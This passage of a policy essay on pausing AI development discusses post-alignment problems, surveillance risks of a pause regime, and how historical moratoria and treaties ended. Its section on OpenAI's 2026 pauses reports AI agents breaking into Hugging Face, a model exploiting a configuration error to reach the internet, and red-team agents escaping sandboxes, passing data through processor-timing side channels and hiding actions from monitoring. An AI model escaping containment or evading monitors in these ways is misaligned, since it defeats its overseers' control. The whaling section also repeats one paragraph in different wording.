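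The other weak point is the assumption that governments will buy the right amount of safety once they can afford it. In a 2019 discussion of the first version of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. The Cold War supports Shulman's objection, since the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads between 1950 and 1986 even as they grew much richer. A pause agreement would limit that rivalry in AI, but its members could still spend their growing wealth on other weapons.

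## Which political and moral questions should be worked on before AI resumes?

An aligned AI system does what its developers or users intend, and they may intend something terrible. A dictator with an aligned superintelligence might never lose power. Well-meaning people with one could also make a moral mistake that nobody can later correct. So even if researchers solved alignment, people would still have to decide who controls superintelligence, what it is for, and how to treat minds that aren't human.

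### What alignment leaves open

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single government or company to do so (*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). Its members could at least check one another. But China would be unlikely to sign a pause that it expected to end with such a coalition building superintelligence.

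The treatment of AI systems raises problems that no existing constitution was written for. If a country of 50 million voters decided that AI systems may be conscious and gave them the vote, a company running 60 million copies of one model could win every election. If the country instead gave them no protection, and they can suffer, it could be guilty of cruelty on an enormous scale. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society shared with trillions of AI beings would look like. Governments would find it easier to agree on rules during a pause, before anyone's fortune depends on owning the copies.

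Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, calls these "post-alignment problems". His list also includes the treatment of animals, permanent mass unemployment, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. He argues that failing at one of them could be catastrophic, while most research addresses only one at a time. If there were eight such problems and people had an independent 80% chance of solving each, they would have a 17% chance of solving all eight (0.8⁸). In practice the chances are surely linked, since a wiser government would do better on most of the problems. That is a reason to look for something that helps with all of them.

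### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill's answer was the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a lasting low risk of catastrophe, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. Ord suggested a reflection of centuries or more. In an interview quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years.

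Security has to come first because small risks add up over such periods. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI come to about 9% a century. At that rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is

0.91¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.008%

or about 1 in 12,000. To have a 90% chance, humanity would have to cut the risk to roughly 0.1% a century, some 90 times lower. A pause would achieve nothing like this, because nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens would still exist. Thirty years is also only 0.3% of MacAskill's 10,000. People could spend a pause on the few decisions that have to come before the restart, and try to leave the rest open.

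MacAskill's later idea of viatopia suits that smaller task better. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. It is an intermediate state, and the long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill compares humanity to lost travellers who don't know where they should go but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

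MacAskill looks for things a society would want whatever its goals, such as material wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. He would also add ways of helping people reflect on their values and of letting better arguments win over time. He prefers this to two older approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but past designs usually look dreadful to later generations. Others fix the most urgent problem and then the next one, which gives little guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once.

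His list is provisional, and parts of it conflict. He wants a wide range of futures to remain possible, but he also wants the arrangements that protect them to be hard to overturn. A constitution that is hard to change is good protection against a coup, but it also makes the drafters' mistakes hard to correct.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would need a world government. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he observes that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, no single decision rebuilt the world's cities around cars. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to control far more than weapons and laboratories.

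Hanson also worries that the reflection would never end. People raised in a static world might come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Suppose ten governments vote on whether to end it, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The decision has an 11% chance of passing if it must be unanimous and an 88% chance if seven votes are enough.

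Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from pursuing their own interests for so long. Such institutions could easily come to enforce conformity. A state that could prevent all lasting change could also silence people who disagreed with it, and there isn't much point in reflecting without disagreement.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a static world might think less clearly. Businesses lose money and armies lose wars when they misunderstand the world. If false beliefs had no such consequences, people might adopt whatever beliefs were pleasant or raised their standing with their friends. Without economic growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to do so. The essay's example is Japan, which shut out most of the world for over two centuries,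 apparently without making any great intellectual advance.

Supporters of the long reflection have several replies. Ord doesn't want a single world state, which he thinks could itself increase the risk of catastrophe. He would prefer only the binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader argued that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than competition that gradually destroyed everything people value. The reader added that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly, so people might adapt well to a static one. Hanson answered that he would still prefer an unregulated "Age of Em", the economy of emulated human minds described in his book, to an endless reflection. He also doubted that a long reflection would lead to rules that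 improved the future.

Hanson's objection is strong against a plan to prevent irreversible change everywhere for thousands of years, but weaker against a pause that restricts one technology for a few decades. He accepts that it might be possible to "slow change in a few limited areas for limited times" before especially important decisions. His point about habit still applies to a pause, though. After 30 years, anyone under about 40 would barely remember AI development, and many people's careers would depend on keeping it stopped.

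### How does philosophy make progress?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and the guest in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, doubts that giving people more time to reflect would be enough. Commenting on MacAskill's essay, Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so nobody knows how to set up a debate in which the better ones win. He thinks most people lack both the mental capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. Moral debate is also partly a competition for status, and few people will admit this because doing so would lower their status.

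Dai's proposed remedy is metaphilosophy, the study of how people make progress in philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as a method that may work on any kind of problem but is painfully slow, so it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Philosophers once tried to answer questions about nature directly, but they did far more good by helping to develop the scientific method. Logic did something similar for mathematics. Dai hopes philosophers could do the same for philosophy.

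Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer at any time and never signals that it has finished. If the computer works, its answer will eventually stop changing, but nobody watching can tell whether it already has. Someone who depended on such a machine without understanding it would at least protect it while it ran. Dai thinks stopping technological progress is one way to protect philosophy.

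One critic of the essay replied that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out parts that scientists can study, but bad at finding answers. Another didn't see how anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy, and would build several models of good reasoning and act only on conclusions acceptable under most of them. Dai thought the models could all fail on a kind of problem that nobody had yet thought to test. He doesn't think a breakthrough is very likely, but thinks a few well-suited people should try.

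Dai wants them to try before developers build stronger AI, because philosophy offers little of the data or quick feedback that makes AI better at mathematics and programming. A persuasive but unwise AI could set philosophy back by convincing people that their bad ideas are good. But Dai has also noted that philosophy doesn't have to wait for physical experiments, so AI might speed it up more than it speeds up science.

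Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful. This pseudonymous blogger gives "maybe 60% odds" that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI would probably get closer to them than people do even if it couldn't. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, but they acquired some anyway as their general intelligence grew, and AI might do the same. The blogger also describes two ways to help it along:

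- In an "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best systems then grade the next generation. This assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce.
- Carl Shulman would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways and test them on questions with checkable answers. People would then trust the most accurate ones on moral questions. This assumes that the same habits of reasoning work for both kinds of question.

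Philosophers could build the first rung of the ladder during a freeze, because it needs only existing models and some fine-tuning. Shulman's plan starts with superintelligences, which the freeze forbids, but philosophers could try a small version of it. They could give today's models different rules of reasoning and check whether the rules that produce the best forecasts also produce the arguments that philosophers rate most highly. If they don't, that would be a reason to be wary of relying on the full plan later.

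### Why Dickens would pause first

Dickens thinks research alone won't solve the post-alignment problems if transformative AI arrives within a decade. He compares them to philosophical problems that have seen little progress in 300 years, and where nobody knows how much work remains. AI companies work on alignment, but he says they mostly ignore these problems. He credits Anthropic with a weak effort on a few, such as AI welfare.

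Dickens considers three alternatives to an immediate pause. People could study which research would help with every problem at once, but eventually they have to choose a strategy. They could build human-level AI first and use it to solve the problems, but they would still have to stop before it led to an intelligence explosion. Or they could try to make superintelligence good at philosophy, which he thinks nobody works on full-time. He doubts that a pause is achievable, or even that it would help, but he has stronger doubts about everything else.

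A reader replied that if people can solve these problems, human-level AI can too. Dickens's comparison also weakens his case, because if philosophers made little progress in 300 years, another 30 probably won't settle much. Dickens also says that nearly all moral philosophers consider factory farming wrong, yet it continues, so even a correct answer may change very little.

This suggests that people should work mainly on institutions during a pause. Catholics and Protestants in Europe never settled which of them was right, but most of them eventually learned to live under the same laws. People likewise wouldn't need to share a moral theory to agree that no one may permanently rule the others, or that nobody may create a billion possibly conscious AI systems before a court has considered the systems' interests.

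Dai and MacAskill disagree about when to pause. Dai quotes an estimate by MacAskill that a future in which humanity survives is worth, on average, only 5 to 10% of what it could be, and is surprised that someone so pessimistic would pause only once human-level AI exists. MacAskill's side argues that AI could then help with these problems, and another participant in the discussion guessed that a later pause might be ten times as useful. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. An early pause would provide the inspectors and the precedent for a second, and AI companies could use the time to make their systems better at moral reasoning. This is a good reply if governments can pause twice, but Dai accepts that the right timing is unclear if the political will lasts for only one short pause.

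### Forecasts, fact-checks and assemblies

Some methods for making better decisions together already exist, and researchers have tested a few of them properly. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. The organisers scored each forecast with

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

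where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, in each of four years.

A pause authority could use trained forecasters for questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether inspectors will find a hidden data centre or whether a new algorithm will halve training costs. By the restart, everyone could see whose forecasts had been accurate. But good short-range forecasters may be no better than others at judging an event that has never happened. Forecasting also can't settle moral questions, because no outcome shows who was right.

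Public fact-checking can be cheap. On the social network X, users write notes to correct misleading posts, and X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In a study of about 40,000 posts, a note reduced later reposts by an estimated 46%. The reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12%, because most notes appear after the post has spread. Existing AI could draft notes faster, and a pause would give people time to find out whether readers trust AI-drafted notes.

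Citizens' assemblies spend more time on a single question. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, and these members hear from experts and discuss the question before they vote. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the members who voted supported allowing it for any reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly on AI would have a harder job, because its members would have no experience of what they were judging.

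AI could help such groups find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments on a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the most promising ones. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, which is like four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question.

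The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the 56% result is modest. Members also never spoke to one another or checked facts, and a group can agree on something false. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 British adults and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Anyone who uses AI to guide a debate about restarting AI should therefore publish the instructions given to the model, and perhaps run the same debate with models from rival companies and countries.

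Krueger's reforms address everyday life. Besides access to a human and payment for data, he would give people the right to have a human reconsider important decisions about them, to avoid manipulative technology, and to use services without an account where none is necessary. He would ban AI impersonation of real people and let everyone keep their data out of AI training. He also wants a public reckoning with how people came so close to eliminating their own species, and a process for setting the pace of AI according to the common interest instead of competition.

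European law already gives people a right to human review of many automated decisions, and legislators could build on it. Such reforms would give courts and regulators years of practice at overruling AI systems, which they might badly need after the restart. The question of who controls superintelligence would remain open.

### A regime that outlives its purpose

A pause needs inspectors, lists of chips, and some surveillance of researchers, and a government could use all of these against its critics. It would also decide which uses of the monitored data centres to approve. Today's models are already good enough to read other people's messages, so a freeze on better AI would not prevent mass surveillance. If a government read 10,000 words a day from each of 100 million people, it would need to process 10¹² words, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹² tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Small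 models have sold for about 10 cents per million tokens, so the reading would cost about $130,000 a day. By comparison, East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million.

**Narrow monitoring.** Treaty inspectors could record where chips are and how much training they do, without reading what people ask permitted models. The law could forbid inspectors to pass information to the police for unrelated cases. These limits need outside enforcement, as American experience shows. In 2023 a court opinion revealed that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times, including for information on protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. But inspectors are easier to deceive if they may not look at what a data centre is computing.

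The same agency shouldn't count the chips, punish violations and run the strongest permitted models. On the MIRI draft's Executive Council, the United States and China would each watch for abuses that threatened them. But their rivalry wouldn't protect citizens of either country from their own government, and both governments might welcome an excuse to monitor scientists they find troublesome. Smaller member states could appoint some of the inspectors and publish their own reports. Researchers restricted by the agreement should be able to appeal to judges who don't work for the pause authority.

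**Renewal votes.** Legislatures could let the monitoring powers expire unless they vote to renew them, but expiry dates are a weak check. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two for years.

If renewal votes are a real check, they can also end a pause too early. The table gives the chance that a pause survives every vote for 30 years, assuming the votes are independent:

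| Chance of renewal at each vote | Vote every 2 years | Vote every 5 years | Vote every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 59% | 81% |
| 95% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| 99% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

It would help to require a second vote, so that a failed vote left the powers in place for one more year and they expired only if legislators rejected them again. If each vote had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of two failures in a row would be 1%. A pause with votes every five years would then have about a 95% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 59% with single votes. Legislators who really wanted to end it would need only one extra year. Votes are a much weaker safeguard in a dictatorship, where the legislature approves whatever the ruler wants, so the other member countries might have to insist on limits on the monitoring itself.

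### Will the world be wiser in 30 years?

Some supporters of a long pause think ordinary progress would make people wise enough to restart AI. Since 1926, most countries have given women the vote, empires have broken up, and people have become far healthier and better educated. If such progress continued, these supporters argue, the people who restarted AI would be wiser than anyone alive today, even without a special programme of reflection.

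Looking at a whole century makes political progress seem more reliable than it is over a few decades. Putting off a major decision for 30 years in 1910 would have left it to the governments of 1940, while waiting from 1960 to 1990 would have worked out much better. The recent trend isn't encouraging. The V-Dem Institute, which tracks political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in over 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. Even during a pause, today's AI could make this worse by flooding elections with propaganda and making dissent easier to find.

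Average wisdom also matters less than the wisdom of the few governments able to restart AI. If two powers run the pause and each independently has a 70% chance of reasonably sane leadership in a given year, there is only a 49% chance that both have it. A fixed restart date would then have about even odds of falling in a year when both are sanely led, which is a reason to let governments wait for a better year.

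It seems risky to assume that the world will grow wiser by default. A head of government who is 60 in year 30 of the pause is about 30 now, and many of the voters haven't been born yet. Schools could teach those children to weigh evidence and make forecasts, and could run small citizens' assemblies in class. Governments shouldn't use these lessons to teach them whether AI ought to resume.

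## How have earlier moratoria ended?

Governments that hope to restart AI development at a good time will need some way to recognise it, and earlier agreements offer few models. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the 1920s to the Paris Agreement and found none that sets out conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its aim. Their exit clauses mostly cover members that want to leave before then. Pauses in scientific research have come closer to having a planned ending.

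### Two pauses that ended in new rules

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and seven colleagues met at MIT to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different species. They worried, for example, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. That July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards and someone had worked out how to contain them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied.

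In February 1975, after a seven-month pause, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. The precautions included special laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had set up an advisory committee four months earlier. The committee met straight after the conference and backed its recommendations, and NIH turned many of them into rules in June 1976. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

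The scientists' agreement did not bind everyone else. On the day NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council halted the higher-risk experiments for some months while a board of ordinary residents studied them, then allowed them with extra safeguards.

The second pause was less conclusive. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Virologists had been arguing since 2011 about experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. Earlier in 2014, staff at one federal laboratory had mishandled anthrax and staff at another had found forgotten vials of smallpox.

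The government said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let about half continue. During the pause, a consultancy wrote a study of more than 1,000 pages on the research's risks and benefits, and an advisory board recommended extra review for the most dangerous proposals. The health department adopted a review procedure in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted three years and two months.

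The argument continued under the new procedure. The review panel examined only a handful of projects in its first few years, and some politicians later suspected that research of this kind had caused the Covid pandemic. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, a deadline they missed.

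Both pauses ended when particular people finished a task they had been given. The scientists who had stopped work wanted to resume it, so they had a reason to keep the process moving. But the task was to write rules, and people can write rules without making an experiment any safer. Geneticists could at least test their rules by starting with the safest work and relaxing the precautions when nothing went wrong. AI developers could do the same with models slightly stronger than today's, but not with a superintelligence whose first failure might be irreversible.

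### A ban that outlived its review

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments set catch limits for large whales, voted to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Hunting had brought several species close to extinction. The decision required the commission to assess the effects of the zero limits by 1990 and to consider other limits.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to ban commercial whaling by setting catch limits at zero. Changing the limits required three-quarters of the votes cast, which was 24 in that vote, so the ban would have failed if two countries had switched from yes to no. The same rule then made the ban hard to lift, because countries with just over a quarter of the votes could block any limit above zero.

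The commission's scientists designed a procedure that calculates safe catches from whale surveys and past hunting records, and tested it on whale populations simulated over 100 years. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. The commission accepted the procedure a year later but would not use it without a system of inspection, and talks about inspection stalled in 2006. By then many members opposed whaling on principle, no matter how many whales there were. In 2018 Japan proposed allowing some commercial hunting again. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes cast and got 27.

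Some countries hunt whales commercially despite the International Whaling Commission's moratorium. Norway formally objected in 1982, so the ban never applied to it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland followed in 2006. Japan spent three decades killing whales under permits for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters.

Opponents of whaling can fairly call the ban a success. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have recovered from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000. But a government that joined an AI pause because the text promised a review would have reason to worry. The whaling decision promised only that members would consider other limits. By the time scientists had a method for deciding how much hunting was safe, many members had changed their minds about whaling, and the ban stayed in place. This resembles Matthew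 Barnett's fear that a temporary AI pause would become permanent.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while their diplomats tried to negotiate a permanent ban. They signed no treaty and agreed on no rule for ending the pause. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it beforehand.

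The negotiators could not agree on inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would find out how much they had exaggerated the number of weapons they could deliver. Eisenhower and Kennedy also faced demands at home to end the moratorium so that the United States could test small battlefield weapons (Burr and Montford 2003).

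The Soviet Union was the first to resume nuclear testing. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare, and on 1 September they exploded a bomb. They set off more than 50 in a little over two months, including the largest in history. The Soviet government acknowledged that fallout harms living things but put national security first, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023).

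The United States responded two weeks later with its own tests, all underground. It did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed, according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*. Kennedy had hesitated for political reasons, and the country had also let its preparations lapse. Having learned from this delay, American military leaders supported a test ban treaty in 1963 on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly.

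Parties to an AI pause would face the same problem. A country that kept its chips installed and its engineers in practice would be hard to surprise, but its rivals might take this as a sign that it planned to leave the pause.

The moratorium lasted two years and ten months, and its collapse helped bring about a more durable treaty. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public alarm about fallout with forcing the governments back to negotiation. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect explosions from a distance. It left underground tests legal, which avoided the dispute over inspections. Both superpowers kept testing underground, and the National Security Archive (2013) describes tests that leaked radioactive gas across borders. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history came after the treaty.

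### Treaties with an end date or a way out

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed not to start new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States gave up 13 that it was already building, though it finished two of them as aircraft carriers. The treaty also limited replacement ships to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

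Finke gets this treaty's dates wrong, saying that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) shows that the treaty took effect in August 1923 and would run until the end of 1936, a little over 13 years. It would then continue until two years after any of its five members gave notice, when it would end for all of them. Finke also says that leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires six months' notice, but it requires three. Neither error affects his main finding.

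Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the first opportunity. It no longer accepted a smaller navy than the other two large powers. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, replied that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets. He also pointed out that the two years of notice left time to negotiate (Hull (1934), *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The powers met in London during that time, but Japan walked out in January 1936. The *Los Angeles Times* of the period wrote, "So now for a naval race!" (quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute). In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty's limit had been 35,000. Its designers had started work before Japan gave notice.

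The treaty had drawbacks even while it was in force. It didn't limit the number of warships below 10,000 tons, so navies competed in cruisers of almost exactly that size until another treaty restricted those in 1930. An AI agreement that limited only training compute would likewise push developers towards better algorithms. The naval treaty required a conference after eight years to consider changes in response to scientific developments, but it had no similar provision for a member that had outgrown its place in the ranking. If a pause froze China's position behind the United States, China might feel much as Japan did.

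The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. The treaty ended the following June, and a day later Russia abandoned a separate agreement on nuclear missiles.

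New START had a similar withdrawal clause, but neither side used it. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. In 2021, days before it was due to expire, the two governments extended it for the full five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without formally withdrawing. When the treaty expired in February 2026, its one extension had been used, so the two governments would have needed a new agreement to keep its limits binding.

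A treaty with a fixed term can also become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. North Korea had given notice of withdrawal in 1993, then changed its mind before the notice period ended. It gave notice again in 2003, but many governments still don't accept that it has legally left.

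One agreement outside Finke's survey does have something like a relaxation condition. A 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans mining in Antarctica, and from 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it. Members may lift the ban only if binding rules are in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. Like the people at Asilomar, they would have to write rules but would not have to show that the activity had become safe.

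### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company first paused because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. The largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered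 "more evidence of alignment", but the company did not say how much would be enough.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had by then introduced new safety and security requirements but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It had also built a test based on the July break-in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of the test's simulations, while Astra did so in none.

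Twenty-three days after the restart, OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. This time it told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet, according to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one experiment they exchanged information between isolated systems by measuring tiny differences in processor timing.

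OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Its models now train without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages. The company announced the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which assess AI risks, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

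These pauses were real and apparently expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. But the company set its own conditions for restarting, decided when it had met them, and told the public afterwards. The September escape suggests that the August conditions were too weak, although a careless configuration can also lead to an escape when the rules are good.

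Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This minimum doesn't show outsiders what has to change before training starts. Anthropic once had a more general commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The company's reason, which would not apply in a coordinated pause, was that one developer stopping alone could leave the lead to less careful ones.

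### What carries over to AI

The third column below shows what would happen if the people involved could not agree on a next step:

| Case | How long it held | Without a new agreement | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Scientists keep waiting, voluntarily | A conference replaced it with safety rules |
| Nuclear tests | 2 years 10 months | Either side may test | The Soviet Union resumed |
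| Gain-of-function funding | 3 years 2 months | Funding stays frozen | A new review policy; another suspension in 2025 |
| Commercial whaling | Since 1986 | The ban continues | It hasn't, though three countries hunt |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 13 years 4 months | Limits continue until a member gives notice | Japan gave notice |
| ABM Treaty | Almost 30 years | Limits continue until a member leaves | The United States left |
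| New START | 15 years | Limits expire | It expired |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI decides | OpenAI restarted it |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | OpenAI decides | OpenAI resumed training |

The default in the third column seems to matter as much as any promise to review. Whaling stayed banned and the nuclear limits lapsed largely because of what the texts provided for if negotiations failed. The drafters of an AI pause will have to choose between these defaults, and both are dangerous. If the limits expire automatically, AI development could restart after a failed negotiation before anyone has made it safe, but if they continue, a minority could keep them in place long after the danger has passed.

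In the test moratorium and in the Washington and ABM treaties, one dissatisfied power ended the arrangement for everyone. The Soviet Union and Japan had begun preparing before they ended theirs. These few cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't provide odds for an AI agreement. They do suggest that inspectors should look for preparations as well as violations.

**Commercial value.** Recombinant DNA had almost no commercial value in 1974, although Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist who co-invented it, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The scientists who observed the Berg letter gave up some months of research. Whaling was a shrinking industry by 1982. AI companies are among the most valuable in the world, and a pause could cost some of them most of their expected profits, so they and their investors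 would press for a restart from the first day.

The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice to withdraw, and its schedule allowed about three years to build a battleship, so rivals had time to notice a new ship and start their own. A large AI training run takes only months. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would become nine times as efficient during a two-year notice period, and about 1.7 times as efficient during the six months that the ABM Treaty required. A long notice period would help only if the limits stayed in force during it and inspectors could still verify compliance.

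The naval treaty required its members to sink surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets, usually within 18 months, and foreign observers could count the ships that remained. But a government that deletes a dangerous AI model can't prove that nobody kept a copy. Japan still had to build every new ship after it left the treaty, whereas a country that left an AI pause with a hidden copy of a strong model could have it running in many data centres within days, provided it still had the chips.

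## Who should decide when to resume, and on what conditions?

A relaxation condition specifies when the members of a pause agreement may loosen its limits, for example by raising the compute cap tenfold. A termination condition specifies when the agreement ends. Finke treats termination as an extreme kind of relaxation, because a high enough cap restricts nobody. He expects governments to raise the cap in steps.

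Finke judges a condition by four standards, given here in his order of importance. It should be accurate, so that governments can meet it only when AI development has become safe enough. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving each government a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. It should be verifiable, so that rivals can't argue about whether they have met it. And it should have a successful precedent in earlier treaties. Accuracy often conflicts with verifiability, since progress in safety research is hard to measure. Finke assumes that the governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

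### Seven kinds of condition

Finke grades seven kinds of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
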